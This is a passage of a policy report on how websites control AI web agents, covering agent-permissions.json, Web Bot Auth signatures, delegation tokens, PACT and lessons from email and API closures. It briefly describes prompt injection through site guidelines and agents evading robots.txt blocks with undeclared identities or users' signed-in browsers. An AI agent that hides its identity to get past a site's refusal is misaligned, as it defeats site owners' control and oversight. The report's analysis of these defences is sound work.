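OpenAI's argument therefore seems weak for fetchers that store pages and reuse them for other people. It is much stronger for a web agent that buys a kettle in one user's signed-in browser, because that visit serves only that user. But placing an order involves much more than reading pages, and robots.txt has no way to express rules about ordering.

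### The IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences

The IETF is working on a way for sites to say what AI companies may do with their content. This avoids the problem of the 63 names, since a site describes a use and does not have to list every crawler. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two uses in their draft of August 19, 2026. One is training a model that generates content. The other is search, which they limit to applications that mainly direct people to the original page. The kettle shop could allow search and refuse training with one line:

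```
search=y, train-ai=n
```

If a site doesn't mention a use, its preference on that use is unknown. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies by default. Recipients may choose whether to follow a preference, although the law in some countries may attach obligations to it.

The working group has had trouble agreeing even on this much. In October 2025 its chairs told members that the last call, the group's final round of comments before a draft moves forward, had failed. The group had already moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. By March 2026 it had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to meeting minutes (IETF, 2026). In the August draft, Keller and Thomson still mark both definitions as lacking consensus.

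The hardest disagreement is over AI answers. EDRLab, a publishing-technology group, says publishers and search engines both want people to find content, but publishers find it unacceptable for services to answer a question without sending anyone to the source. The August draft's definition of search excludes summaries, and no other category covers them, so a publisher cannot use this vocabulary to refuse an AI summary while staying in search results.

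In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa objects that the discussion centers on publishers, and that a broad refusal could take away summaries, translations and assistants that readers depend on. The objection was to an earlier definition of training, which covered any use of content to produce or refine a model. The August version covers only uses that change the model's learned parameters, so summarizing a page with a finished model would no longer count as training.

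Even a finished vocabulary would not help the kettle shop much with web agents, because it covers what happens to content after somebody has fetched it. The shop could not use it to state that an agent may read a page but needs a person's approval before placing an order.

### What agent-permissions.json adds

Marro and colleagues designed a second file for this purpose, agent-permissions.json. A site puts it at a fixed address, as with robots.txt, and can link to a different version from an individual page. The kettle shop's might look like this:

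```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01",
    "author": "Kettle shop"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#place-order",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "human_in_the_loop": true,
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 5, "window_seconds": 3600 }
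      } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#review", "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Order more than ten kettles at once.",
      "exceptions": "MAY do so for a registered trade account." }
  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "mcp", "endpoint": "https://kettles.example/mcp",
      "description": "Search for, order and track kettles" }
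  ]
}
```

Under these rules, an agent may read anything on the site. It may press the order button up to five times an hour if a person confirms, but it may not post a review. The limit on bulk orders is written in ordinary English because no single button corresponds to it. The last entry points agents to the shop's MCP server, which Marro and colleagues want them to prefer to the page.

By comparison, robots.txt can only allow or block access to addresses. It can't let an agent read the checkout page but stop it from pressing a button there, or require a person's confirmation. It does let a site set rules for particular crawlers by name, whereas none of the fields that Marro and colleagues describe singles out an agent. A shop using their file therefore doesn't have to maintain a list of agents, but it also can't use the file to favor a partner's agent over a rival's.

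Agents can follow the two kinds of rule with very different reliability. If the automation program that clicks for the agent supports the file, it checks the rules for each element before clicking and blocks any forbidden click, whatever the language model outputs. The English guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model may misinterpret them or fail to follow them. A hostile site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, planting text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

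In either case, the shop writes the rule and the agent provider's software carries it out. Marro and colleagues have written a Python library for this, and hope the makers of popular agent software will switch its checks on by default. Most people would then leave them on. But a provider could switch them off, and the shop might not find out.

If agents did obey, the file would give sites more power than declared tools do. The shop could forbid agents to press Cancel even on the ordinary page, and the user would have to cancel by hand. Marro and colleagues expect agents to check a site's guidelines against their own policies and the user's intent, which in practice leaves the agent provider to settle conflicts between them. Pattison and colleagues would put the burden on the site, which could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm and would have to use the least restrictive means.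 That test would probably allow a cap on orders per hour but not a ban on cancelling.

It is too early to say whether agents would comply. Marro and colleagues suspect that many would if they had the chance, because an agent that follows published rules is less likely to run into blocks and puzzles. Kim and colleagues found that bots comply less with stricter rules, which is discouraging because this file allows much stricter rules than robots.txt. But the bots they studied included scrapers, which are built to collect as much data as possible, while an agent that orders a kettle brings the shop $60. That trade resembles the old exchange between search engines and sites fairly closely. The similarity is stronger for placing orders than for comparing prices or cancelling, where the shop and the user want different things. Marro and colleagues expect less interest from sites that depend on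 advertising, which lose money when an agent visits in place of a person.

### When sites stop asking

If fetchers ignore a site's permission file, the site can still refuse their requests at its server, but how easily depends on how openly they identify themselves. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT-User gave its name and sent all its requests from a single network owned by Microsoft, so a shop could block it with one rule. xAI's fetcher made 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses under ordinary browser names. In a random sample of 100, 62 came from internet and phone companies, as requests from human customers would. To keep that fetcher out, the shop would have to screen every visitor. Blocking by name therefore most affects the companies that are open about their fetchers, and gives the others a reason to stay hidden.

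Cloudflare reported a case of this kind in August 2025. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare found that Perplexity was using undeclared names and switching between networks to read pages on sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Pattison and colleagues see such behavior as the start of an arms race, in which early AI agents disregarded robots.txt, sites came to treat all automated traffic as malicious, and developers found ways around each new defense. Marro and colleagues likewise describe site owners who refuse anything that looks automated because they can't tell useful agents from harmful ones.

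Sites may have turned to blanket blocking because their permission files were ignored. The order of events fits this explanation, but neither paper tests it. Sites had other reasons to block, including server costs and copyright, and blocking tools had become free and easy to install. Not every site has turned to blanket blocking. Only seven of the 600 startup sites that Mehri and colleagues contacted refused the researchers' own fetcher. However, these companies have more to gain from visitors than most, and they may guard their other pages more closely than robots.txt.

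A small shop that wants to block agents has little choice but to hire a traffic intermediary, since it can't track thousands of changing addresses. The intermediary may also take over the requests the shop makes to agents in its robots.txt file. Cloudflare manages part of that file for some of its customers, and Mehri and colleagues point out that the site's owner may not have chosen the rules in that part. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that agents' access now depends on how intermediaries enforce rules. If the kettle shop wants to admit only agents that respect its order limit, it has to rely on the intermediary to identify them, and the intermediary needs more to go on than a name that any program can copy.

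## Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard under which agents and crawlers sign their requests with a cryptographic key. Because only the holder of the key can produce the signature, the kettle shop could tell that today's request comes from the same source as yesterday's requests, which caused no problems. It still wouldn't know which customer sent the agent, or how much that customer agreed to spend. Separate proposals cover those questions, and some are designed to keep the shop from learning who anyone is.

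### How an agent signs a request

The agent provider signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the procedure. Suppose the provider owns the domain agent.example and its agent is about to open the page for the K200 kettle.

1. The provider publishes its public key in a file at a fixed address on agent.example.
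2. The agent signs selected parts of its request with the private key and adds three lines to the request.
3. The shop reads the address in the request, downloads the public key from it, and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The shop decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

The signed request might look like this, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

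```
GET /kettles/k200 HTTP/1.1
Host: kettles.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
    keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:gHzpLNeH...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the address of the agent's public key. `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed, which here is the shop's domain, the type of request, the page and the key's address. It also gives the signature's start and expiry times, which are five minutes apart. An impostor could copy the line naming agent.example, but without the private key it could not sign a new request that passes the check.

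The shop can do the checking itself or leave it to a traffic intermediary. A small shop that already pays Cloudflare to filter its visitors will probably leave it to Cloudflare.

### What a valid signature proves

The signature proves that someone with a key published at agent.example signed the listed parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. If the shop already knows which company owns agent.example, it can reasonably attribute the request to that company. If the domain is unfamiliar, the shop can only recognize it if it appears again. A provider with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again under a new one.

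The signature may also cover as little as the shop's domain and the key's address. Anyone who obtains a request signed that way can attach the signature to a different request to the same shop until the signature expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The signature in the example above is safer because it also covers the type of request and the page, but it doesn't cover the body, where an order form would put the number of kettles. Unless the agent also signs a digest of the body, which is optional, someone could change an order for one kettle into an order for sixty.

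Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out the user's identity. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating the end user, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions, and assigning reputations to bots. Meunier and Major also warn against tying keys to individual people, because sites could use such keys to track them. An agent buying a kettle for a loyal customer could therefore present the same identity as an agent copying every price for a rival shop, if both run on the same provider's service.

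A site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. Most requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that their protocol gives a site no grounds for treating those senders differently. But the protocol lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. If enough sites did this, senders would in practice have to sign, though signing would remain formally voluntary.

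If someone steals the provider's private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its file, but it can't alert the sites that have already saved a copy. Those sites keep accepting the stolen key until their copies expire, which takes a day with the settings in the draft's example. The shop, however, can block agent.example immediately.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF approved the working group on October 23, 2025, and gave it until April 2026 to submit a method of authentication for approval. At a meeting that November, several participants wanted the group to define the problem first, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals to do so (IETF 2025). The current working-group draft is dated September 1, 2026. Cloudflare is already building on the protocol, as Galilee and colleagues explain, so sites may come to depend on it before the IETF settles its final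 form.

### Why an agent might not sign

An agent that identifies itself honestly is easier to block, as fetchers that give their real names already are. An agent that expects to be refused therefore has little reason to sign. Pattison and colleagues describe how agents such as OpenClaw can instead work through a browser where the user is already signed in, login cookies the user supplies, or a Chrome plugin. An agent using any of these methods can look like the customer to the shop.

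Chen and colleagues found that providers already differ in how openly they identify their fetchers. The incentives are similar for agents that place orders. Providers have more reason to sign their agents' requests when a site offers something in return, such as fewer puzzles or a higher request limit.

It could also help small providers. Meunier and Major point out that the usual alternative, a dedicated block of network addresses, is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to set up. A domain and a key are much cheaper. But a new provider that can prove its identity still has to persuade thousands of sites, or the few companies that filter traffic for them, to let it in.

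### Tying an agent to its user

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the remaining gap: AI agents act for millions of people, but servers see only intermediaries that hide those people from view. One remedy is a delegation token, a signed statement that links a user, an agent and what the agent may do. South and colleagues (2025) proposed a system of authenticated delegation along these lines, which extends OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account on another. For the kettle, a simplified token might contain:

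```
{
  "issuer": "https://kettles.example",
  "user": "customer-4821",
  "agent": "https://agent.example",
  "allowed_actions": ["search", "place_order"],
  "max_total_usd": 60,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The user signs in to the shop, reads what the agent is asking for, and approves it. The shop signs the token and gives it to the agent, which presents it with the order. The shop checks that the token is genuine and still valid, that the agent presenting it is the one it names, and that the order is within the limits. The shop's server would reject an order for sixty kettles, whether the agent had misread the request or followed an instruction that somebody planted on a page. A user who lends the agent a signed-in browser doesn't have this protection, because the agent can then do nearly anything the user can.

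Who can revoke the token depends mostly on who issued it. If the shop did, the user can revoke it in the shop's account settings, and the shop can also revoke it for its own reasons. An identity company such as Google could issue tokens instead. The user could then cut off an agent at many shops from one page, but Google could cut it off too. Each shop would also have to check with Google that a token was still valid, since a shop that checked only the signature would keep accepting a revoked token until it expired. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but means the user has to approve the agent more often. The agent provider can stop its agent from using a token, but it can't make a shop reject a stolen copy.

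The issuer also chooses which permissions exist. A shop could offer `place_order` and leave out `cancel_subscription`, just as it could when declaring tools. With a token, a user would have evidence for the right to delegate that Pattison and colleagues defend, but could not force the shop to honor that right.

Pattison and colleagues want agents to disclose their purpose and the person they act for, and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Disclosure by platforms seems essential. If only the agent discloses, a shop could use the information to show higher prices to customers who send agents, and those customers might never find out.

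Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to future work. Meunier and Major show how a request can carry two signatures, one from a user's agent and one from a remote browser that the agent uses. Together, the signatures show that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act, let alone that a user authorized the agent.

### Vouching for a visitor without naming anyone

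Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let a site limit how much each visitor does without identifying them. Mozilla (2026) argues that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale, so a site only needs to know that each visitor is within a limit. The limit works only if visitors can't easily get new identities. Paid subscriptions and verified phone numbers are hard to get in bulk, and a company that knows a user has one could vouch for that user to other sites.

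Suppose the person buying the kettle subscribes to a VPN, a service that hides its users' network addresses. PACT would work as follows:

1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor" and gives the user's browser a small number of endorsements.
2. At the kettle shop, the browser exchanges one endorsement for a credential from a "Moderator", the party that sets the limits. The shop can be its own Moderator or use an outside service. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.
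3. The credential contains a hidden counter. At each check, the browser proves that the counter meets the Moderator's rule, and the Moderator can raise or lower it without learning its value. Neither the shop nor the Moderator can use the credential to link one visit to another.

An agent could carry its user's credential. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) explains that the site could not tell from the credential alone whether the user or the agent was acting. If the agent broke the rules, the Moderator could reduce the user's access. Alternatively, agent providers could act as Anchors for their own agents, and each site could decide whether to accept them.

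The limits are only as reliable as the Anchors, because each endorsement can become a separate credential. For example, if a Moderator cuts off each credential after 200 abusive requests, an abuser with five endorsements can make 1,000. The Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every visitor the same starting allowance. Mozilla says this means setting the allowance for the weakest Anchor.

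Cloudflare announced PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on June 22, 2026, but it was not live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). The architecture that Schlesinger and colleagues submitted to the IETF that month is an individual draft with no formal standing.

The day after the announcement, rud.is (2026) criticized PACT as a "trust oligopoly". Archive crawlers, security researchers, feed readers, users of the anonymity network Tor and people with unusual browsers may have no company to vouch for them. People could also get around the limits by collecting endorsements in bulk. The obvious fix would be to require proof from the device's hardware, but that would give manufacturers a say over who can use the web. Mozilla also opposes requiring hardware proof, and designed PACT partly to avoid it.

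Mozilla says visitors without an endorsement could still solve a puzzle or create an account, as they do today. That helps for now, but Mozilla also says bots already solve these puzzles faster and more reliably than people. A site that believed this would have little reason to keep offering the puzzle.

The privacy protection also makes a bad decision harder to challenge. If a Moderator wrongly lowers someone's counter, it can't look up that person's earlier visits to find the mistake, because the design prevents it from connecting them. The user could apply for a new credential, but would probably struggle to prove that the first decision was wrong.

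*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies similar cryptography to the bots themselves. Under this proposal, the kettle shop would learn that an agent holds a credential from a certain Anchor, but not which agent it is. If two agents used the same Anchor, the shop could not use the credential to admit its business partner's agent and turn away a competitor's. But the shop would lose a lot, because it could no longer keep a list of individual agents to allow or block, or audit what a particular agent had done.

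| Method | What the site learns | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The address that publishes the agent's key | The site or its intermediary |
| Delegation token | The user's account, the agent and its limits | The user, the issuer or the site |
| PACT, with the user's credential | That the visitor is within a limit | The Moderator or the site |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | That an accepted Anchor approved the agent | The Anchor, or the Moderator once the agent exceeds its limit |

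Knowing more about an agent makes it easier for the shop to hold the agent to account, but also easier to discriminate. For a $60 order, a delegation token seems worth the loss of privacy, since the shop needs the customer's name and address anyway. The shop has much less need to know who is asking when an agent is only reading a product page.

### Who decides which agents are acceptable

A shop that has verified a signature from agent.example still has to decide how to treat the agent. Web Bot Auth includes no reputation system and no way for sites to share their opinions of agents. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "card" on which an agent's operator would state its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. But the operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator can make false claims on it.

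Somebody has to judge the agents, and few shops have time to research every unfamiliar domain. A traffic intermediary can do this much better than a single shop because it sees the same agent at many sites. Cloudflare is especially well placed because it filters traffic for so many sites. It runs a program for recognizing signed agents, and it can check signatures, supply the default filters and offer sites a way to charge. If Cloudflare left a new agent off its list, the agent could have trouble accessing a large share of the web that same day. Each site could override that decision, but many small sites would probably never look at the setting.

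PACT could concentrate power in a similar way. Each site would choose one Moderator, and a Moderator could serve many sites. A user who behaved badly on one site could then lose access to all of them. Mozilla says the risk is limited because sites could switch Moderators and Moderators could choose their own Anchors. But most sites would have a practical reason to pick the biggest Moderator because, as Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge, a larger one sees more of each visitor's behavior and can limit abuse across more sites.

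Hiding agents' identities from sites doesn't remove this pressure. Rescorla and Barnes want a bot to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few Anchors. They also suggest that a large content delivery network, a company that serves pages for many sites, might run its own Anchor. The company could refuse to approve an agent, even though it could not see which of its approved agents was visiting a site.

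Identifying agents also makes it easier to charge them. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl program lets sites ask crawlers for payment, and Galilee and colleagues describe a newer Monetization Gateway for setting up payments from agents. They suggest that a recipe site could profit at a fraction of a cent per page. At half a cent per page, an agent that read 100 pages to find the best kettle would pay 50 cents, which most buyers of a $60 kettle could accept. An archive that copied ten million pages at the same price would owe $50,000.

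The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects to Web Bot Auth largely for this reason. It supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but warns that signatures would make it easier to block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admitted only signed bots on an approved list, researchers, archivists and startups could lose access to public pages. A shop with high prices, for example, would have good reason to refuse price-comparison tools.

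Sites can already block bots by name or network address, and signatures would make that blocking more precise. This could lead sites to admit more agents or fewer. A shop that blocks all agents because it can't tell them apart may let some in once it can. But EFF's worry becomes much more serious if sites start to refuse every unsigned request, because an archive or a researcher would then need somebody's approval just to read a public page.

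Galilee and colleagues set out Cloudflare's general defense, though they do not respond to EFF directly. They call the company "one option, not the whole stack". Anyone can implement the standards it uses, sites choose their own payment processors and agent partners, and Cloudflare says it keeps no privileged access for itself. It also has competitors, including Akamai, which works with the companies TollBit and Skyfire to charge crawlers.

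Open standards make it easier for a shop to leave Cloudflare, but they do much less for an agent that Cloudflare blocks, because the agent can't choose which company filters the shop's traffic. The power to admit agents is therefore fairly concentrated from an agent's point of view, even though it is spread out from a shop's. Cloudflare also sells services to agent developers, including hosting and a browser built for agents. This gives it a reason to keep agents welcome, but it may also compete with some suppliers of the agents it filters.

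### What happened to email

Email went through a similar change. Its original design had no way to verify senders, and by the mid-1990s administrators were struggling with bulk mail. Gamba and colleagues describe how volunteers at organizations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop built shared lists of abusive network addresses that any mail server operator could use. The criteria for listing were fairly transparent, and listed senders could ask to be removed.

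Some of the lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, punishing everyone in a region or on a network for the behavior of a few. Critics called this "digital redlining". But people argued about these decisions in public, in technical forums and through legal challenges.

From the mid-2000s, spammers began sending mail through large networks of hijacked home computers, which blocklists handled badly. Mail providers turned to classifiers, programs that learn to recognize spam from huge collections of messages. The biggest providers had the most messages to learn from. Over the same period, the industry adopted sender authentication. The SPF standard lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and the DKIM standard adds a cryptographic signature, much as Web Bot Auth does for web requests. Providers could then build a reputation for each domain.

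Authentication showed where an email came from, but the large providers still decided whether to deliver it. Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo came to handle a substantial share of the world's email, and their private filters set the rules in practice. Much less spam reached inboxes, but small senders often could not find out why their mail had disappeared. The main industry forum for delivery practices, M3AAWG, restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings, so most of the senders affected have no say there.

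Agents could face the same problem as email senders. Web Bot Auth gives intermediaries a stable identity to attach a reputation to, and Cloudflare, like Gmail, sees far more traffic than a small rival does. A new agent could sign every request correctly and still fail a private reputation check that nobody will explain to its operator.

But the email history doesn't show that authentication caused the concentration. The hijacked computers and the advantage of having more data would have favored large providers anyway. Gamba and colleagues leave open whether inboxes could have become cleaner without the loss of public challenge. If so, intermediaries could probably keep effective filters and still give refused agents a reason and a way to appeal.

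Unlike spam, which hardly anyone wants, an agent can also bring the recipient money, such as the kettle shop's $60. If a filter turns away paying customers, the shop has a reason to complain and can change the setting or hire another company. This protects shopping agents better than it protects archives, which bring the shop no sale, or price-comparison tools, which may send the customer to a cheaper shop.

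If a filter blocks an agent, the agent can sometimes use the customer's own browser instead. A small mail server that Gmail blocks has no similar workaround. This fallback limits how much power an intermediary can gain from signatures, but it also weakens oversight, because the shop can't tell that an agent, rather than the customer, is placing the order.

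## Platforms that close or price their interfaces

A shop that accepts an agent's delegation token today can stop accepting it next year or start charging for it. Owners of earlier APIs have done both, often after other companies had built products on free access. Some of their stated reasons were good, and most of the changes were permanent.

### Facebook, Twitter and Reddit

In the early 2010s, a Facebook app could collect information about its users' friends, even if those friends had never installed it. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this access, and gave existing apps a year to adapt. It cited privacy, with good reason, since a personality quiz had used the access to gather data on up to 87 million people, much of which went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Games and dating apps built around friends lost features, and Facebook never restored the access.

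But Facebook didn't treat all companies equally. Internal emails that a UK parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that it let selected companies, including Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix, keep some access to friends. A platform that can close an API to protect privacy can also use that power against a competitor. In January 2013, Facebook cut off Vine, a video app owned by its rival Twitter, on the day Vine launched.

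Twitter's stated reason for its restrictions fits its actions less well. In January 2023 it blocked independent apps for reading and posting tweets, such as Tweetbot, and then rewrote its developer rules to ban them. In February it announced the end of free API access, which its owner, Elon Musk, blamed on scammers and bots. Yet the new free tier still let a program post 1,500 tweets a month, even though spam bots mostly post. It removed nearly all ability to read tweets, which was the main use for researchers and independent apps. Academics, who had been able to collect 10 million tweets a month for free, lost the most. Twitter later restored free access for public services that post weather and transport alerts, but not for the independent apps.

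In 2023, Reddit set a price of $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. Apollo, a popular independent app for reading Reddit, was making about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed about $20 million a year. That was around $2.50 per user per month, which many users might have paid. But Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, had about 30 days' notice of the price and had already sold yearly subscriptions at the old rate, so he closed the app.

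Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit could not keep subsidizing commercial apps and did not want to give its data to AI companies for free. Thousands of Reddit communities shut temporarily in protest. Reddit exempted some accessibility apps and moderators' tools but kept the price. Apollo might have survived the same price with a year's notice, so for an agent provider that depends on an official interface, the notice period matters as well as the fee.

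### Chrome and the ad blockers

A platform owner can weaken a user's software without banning it or charging for it, as Google did with Manifest V3, a Chrome redesign that limited ad blockers. Google announced the change in 2019 and enforced it over the following years. It removed blockers' ability to inspect each request a page made and immediately decide whether to cancel it.

Google's security argument has some merit, because an extension that can inspect every request can also spy on everything its user does online. On performance, Gamba and colleagues cite research that found typical browsing never used about 90% of the request-blocking rules in EasyList, the main shared blocking list. They also report that extension developers disagree about how much blocking ability the change removed.

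Google is also the largest seller of this advertising. It co-founded the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group that published standards defining unacceptable ad formats in 2017, and since 2019 Chrome has blocked violating ads for all users. The group gave no formal seat to consumer organizations or to the volunteers who maintain filter lists. Google therefore gained influence over which ads people see, and independent blockers lost some of theirs.

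Google hasn't reversed Manifest V3, but the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully in Firefox, and Brave, a browser built on the same code as Chrome, applies the community's filter lists itself. Switching browsers is free and takes a few minutes. If one browser restricted which WebMCP tools agents could call, users could likewise switch, provided a rival browser also supported WebMCP.

### Bank data, the closest parallel

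At first, budgeting apps signed in as the customer, as many web agents do today. The customer gave their bank password to an aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Yodlee that fetches account data for many apps. The aggregator's software signed in to the bank's website and copied the balances and transactions from the page.

Sharing a bank password with an aggregator was risky because the aggregator had to store it, and it gave access to everything in the account, including transfers. The bank could not easily distinguish the aggregator from a thief. A customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change the password, which cut off all the others too.

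With an official API, the customer signs in at the bank and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, much like the delegation tokens proposed for agents. This is much more secure because the aggregator never sees the password, and it gives the customer much more control because they can cancel one app's access without affecting the rest.

It also means that the bank issues the permission and can charge for it. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase told aggregators that it would start charging for data. According to an internal memo that CNBC reported that month, aggregators had sent the bank 1.89 billion requests in June, and customers had initiated only 13% of them. By November JPMorgan had signed agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95% of these requests. An aggregator with millions of users at JPMorgan could hardly refuse, because it couldn't get those users' JPMorgan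 balances from another bank.

The EU and the US treat this bargaining power very differently.

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Banks must open payment accounts to licensed companies when the customer consents | A 2010 law gives customers a right to their data, but a court has blocked enforcement of the detailed rule |
| Fee for basic access | None | Banks negotiate fees with aggregators |
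| Who approves the company | A national regulator | Mostly the bank, through its contracts and risk checks |
| If the API fails | The company may use the customer's online banking page and must identify itself, unless a regulator has exempted the bank | No guaranteed alternative |

The last row is especially relevant to agents because EU law makes a form of fallback browsing a legal right. A bank whose API is slow or broken cannot leave an app without access. This right may not last, because the European Commission proposed in 2023 to drop the general requirement for a permanent fallback, reasoning that banks' APIs should be good enough without one.

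In the US, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule in October 2024 banning banks from charging for access to customer data. Banks sued. Under new leadership, the bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing the old one in the meantime. PYMNTS's *Open Banking Moves From Data Rights to Data Pricing* (2026) describes how, by summer 2026, the argument had shifted from whether to share data to what it should cost.

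By mid-August 2026, the CFPB had not yet replaced its open-banking rule, and nobody could enforce the existing ban on fees. Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) reported on August 5 that the Trump administration was reviewing the bureau's proposal. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported on August 10 that the bureau was moving ahead with lifting the ban. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fee structure the bureau chose.

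Banks' supporters also object to the 2024 rule on security grounds. Marchand (2026), in *Your bank data are being stolen*, argues that the rule forced banks to share data with aggregators, which raised the risk of identity theft. Aggregators do hold a lot of sensitive data. But the court blocked the rule before even the largest banks had to comply, and aggregators had already been using customers' passwords to collect the same data for years. If banks charged more for API access than apps could afford, some apps would probably try to go back to passwords, which would be less secure.

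### How much an owner can charge

A short calculation shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose that having an errand done is worth `v` to the user, and that the site charges a fee `f` each time an agent tries it through an official tool. The tool succeeds with probability `p_t` and costs the agent `c_t` to use, apart from the fee. Browsing the ordinary page succeeds with probability `p_b` and costs `c_b`. The expected gain from each route is:

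```
Tool:      p_t × v − c_t − f
Browsing:  p_b × v − c_b
```

The agent should pay the fee only if the tool's gain is at least as large as browsing's. Rearranging gives the highest acceptable fee:

```
f ≤ (p_t − p_b) × v + (c_b − c_t)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that an errand is worth $5, that the tool succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs $0.02 to run, and that browsing succeeds with probability 0.85 and costs $0.20. The tool's greater reliability is worth 0.10 × $5 = $0.50 and its lower running cost is worth $0.18, so the agent should pay up to $0.68 for it. If the site bars browsing, the agent's only alternative is getting nothing, so it should pay up to 0.95 × $5 − $0.02 = $4.73 for the same tool, about seven times as much.

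The general rule is that the ceiling equals the tool's gain before the fee, $4.73, minus the gain from the best alternative.

| Best alternative to the tool | Gain from the alternative | Highest acceptable fee |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing, as above | $4.05 | $0.68 |
| Better browsing (success 0.94, cost $0.05) | $4.65 | $0.08 |
| The user does the errand by hand, at a cost of $2 in time | $3.00 | $1.73 |
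| None | $0 | $4.73 |

As agents get better at using ordinary web pages, a site that sells access to tools will have to charge less for it if its pages stay open to agents. The site will also have more to gain by closing those pages to agents. For a user who could do the errand by hand, closing the page raises the most the site can charge from $0.68 to $1.73 with the weaker browser, and from $0.08 to $1.73 with the better one.

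These figures are upper limits, and they assume that a failed attempt does no harm beyond its cost. Competition can hold the actual fee well below them. A shop that charged agents $1.73 would lose orders to other shops selling the same kettle, but an agent that needs a user's bank balance, message history or contacts can't get them from a competing platform. Lock-in is therefore a much greater danger when an agent has to work with a user's existing account than when it is shopping around.

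### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Companies use WhatsApp's business API to connect their own systems to the messaging service. An airline can use it to answer passengers, and until recently an AI company could use it to offer a general-purpose assistant that people messaged like any other contact. The closing of the API to these assistants is the clearest recent example of an owner shutting rivals of its own AI product out of an interface. The assistants did not operate users' WhatsApp accounts, so the case concerns reaching users through a platform more than acting for them there.

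On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API. The ban took full effect on January 15, 2026, after which Meta's own assistant was the only one still accessible on WhatsApp, according to Ribera (2026) in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft all withdrew their chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. Meta's spokesperson justified the ban by saying that chatbots had strained systems that were not designed for them, as Reuters reported in *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

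The Italian Competition Authority (2025) responded first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it widened the investigation to include the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend them. Meta complied by offering paid access. From February 16, 2026, rival assistants in Italy had to pay about $0.0691 per reply. In March Meta readmitted rivals across the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). El Output's *WhatsApp opens the door to rival AI chatbots in Europe* reports rates there of between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message.

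At the Italian rate of about seven cents a message, a user who got 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's provider about $41 a month, not counting computing. Few free assistants could cover that. Other businesses at the time paid nothing to answer customers through the same API. Meta did not charge for these replies, which it calls service messages, between November 2024 and October 2026 (Meta, 2026).

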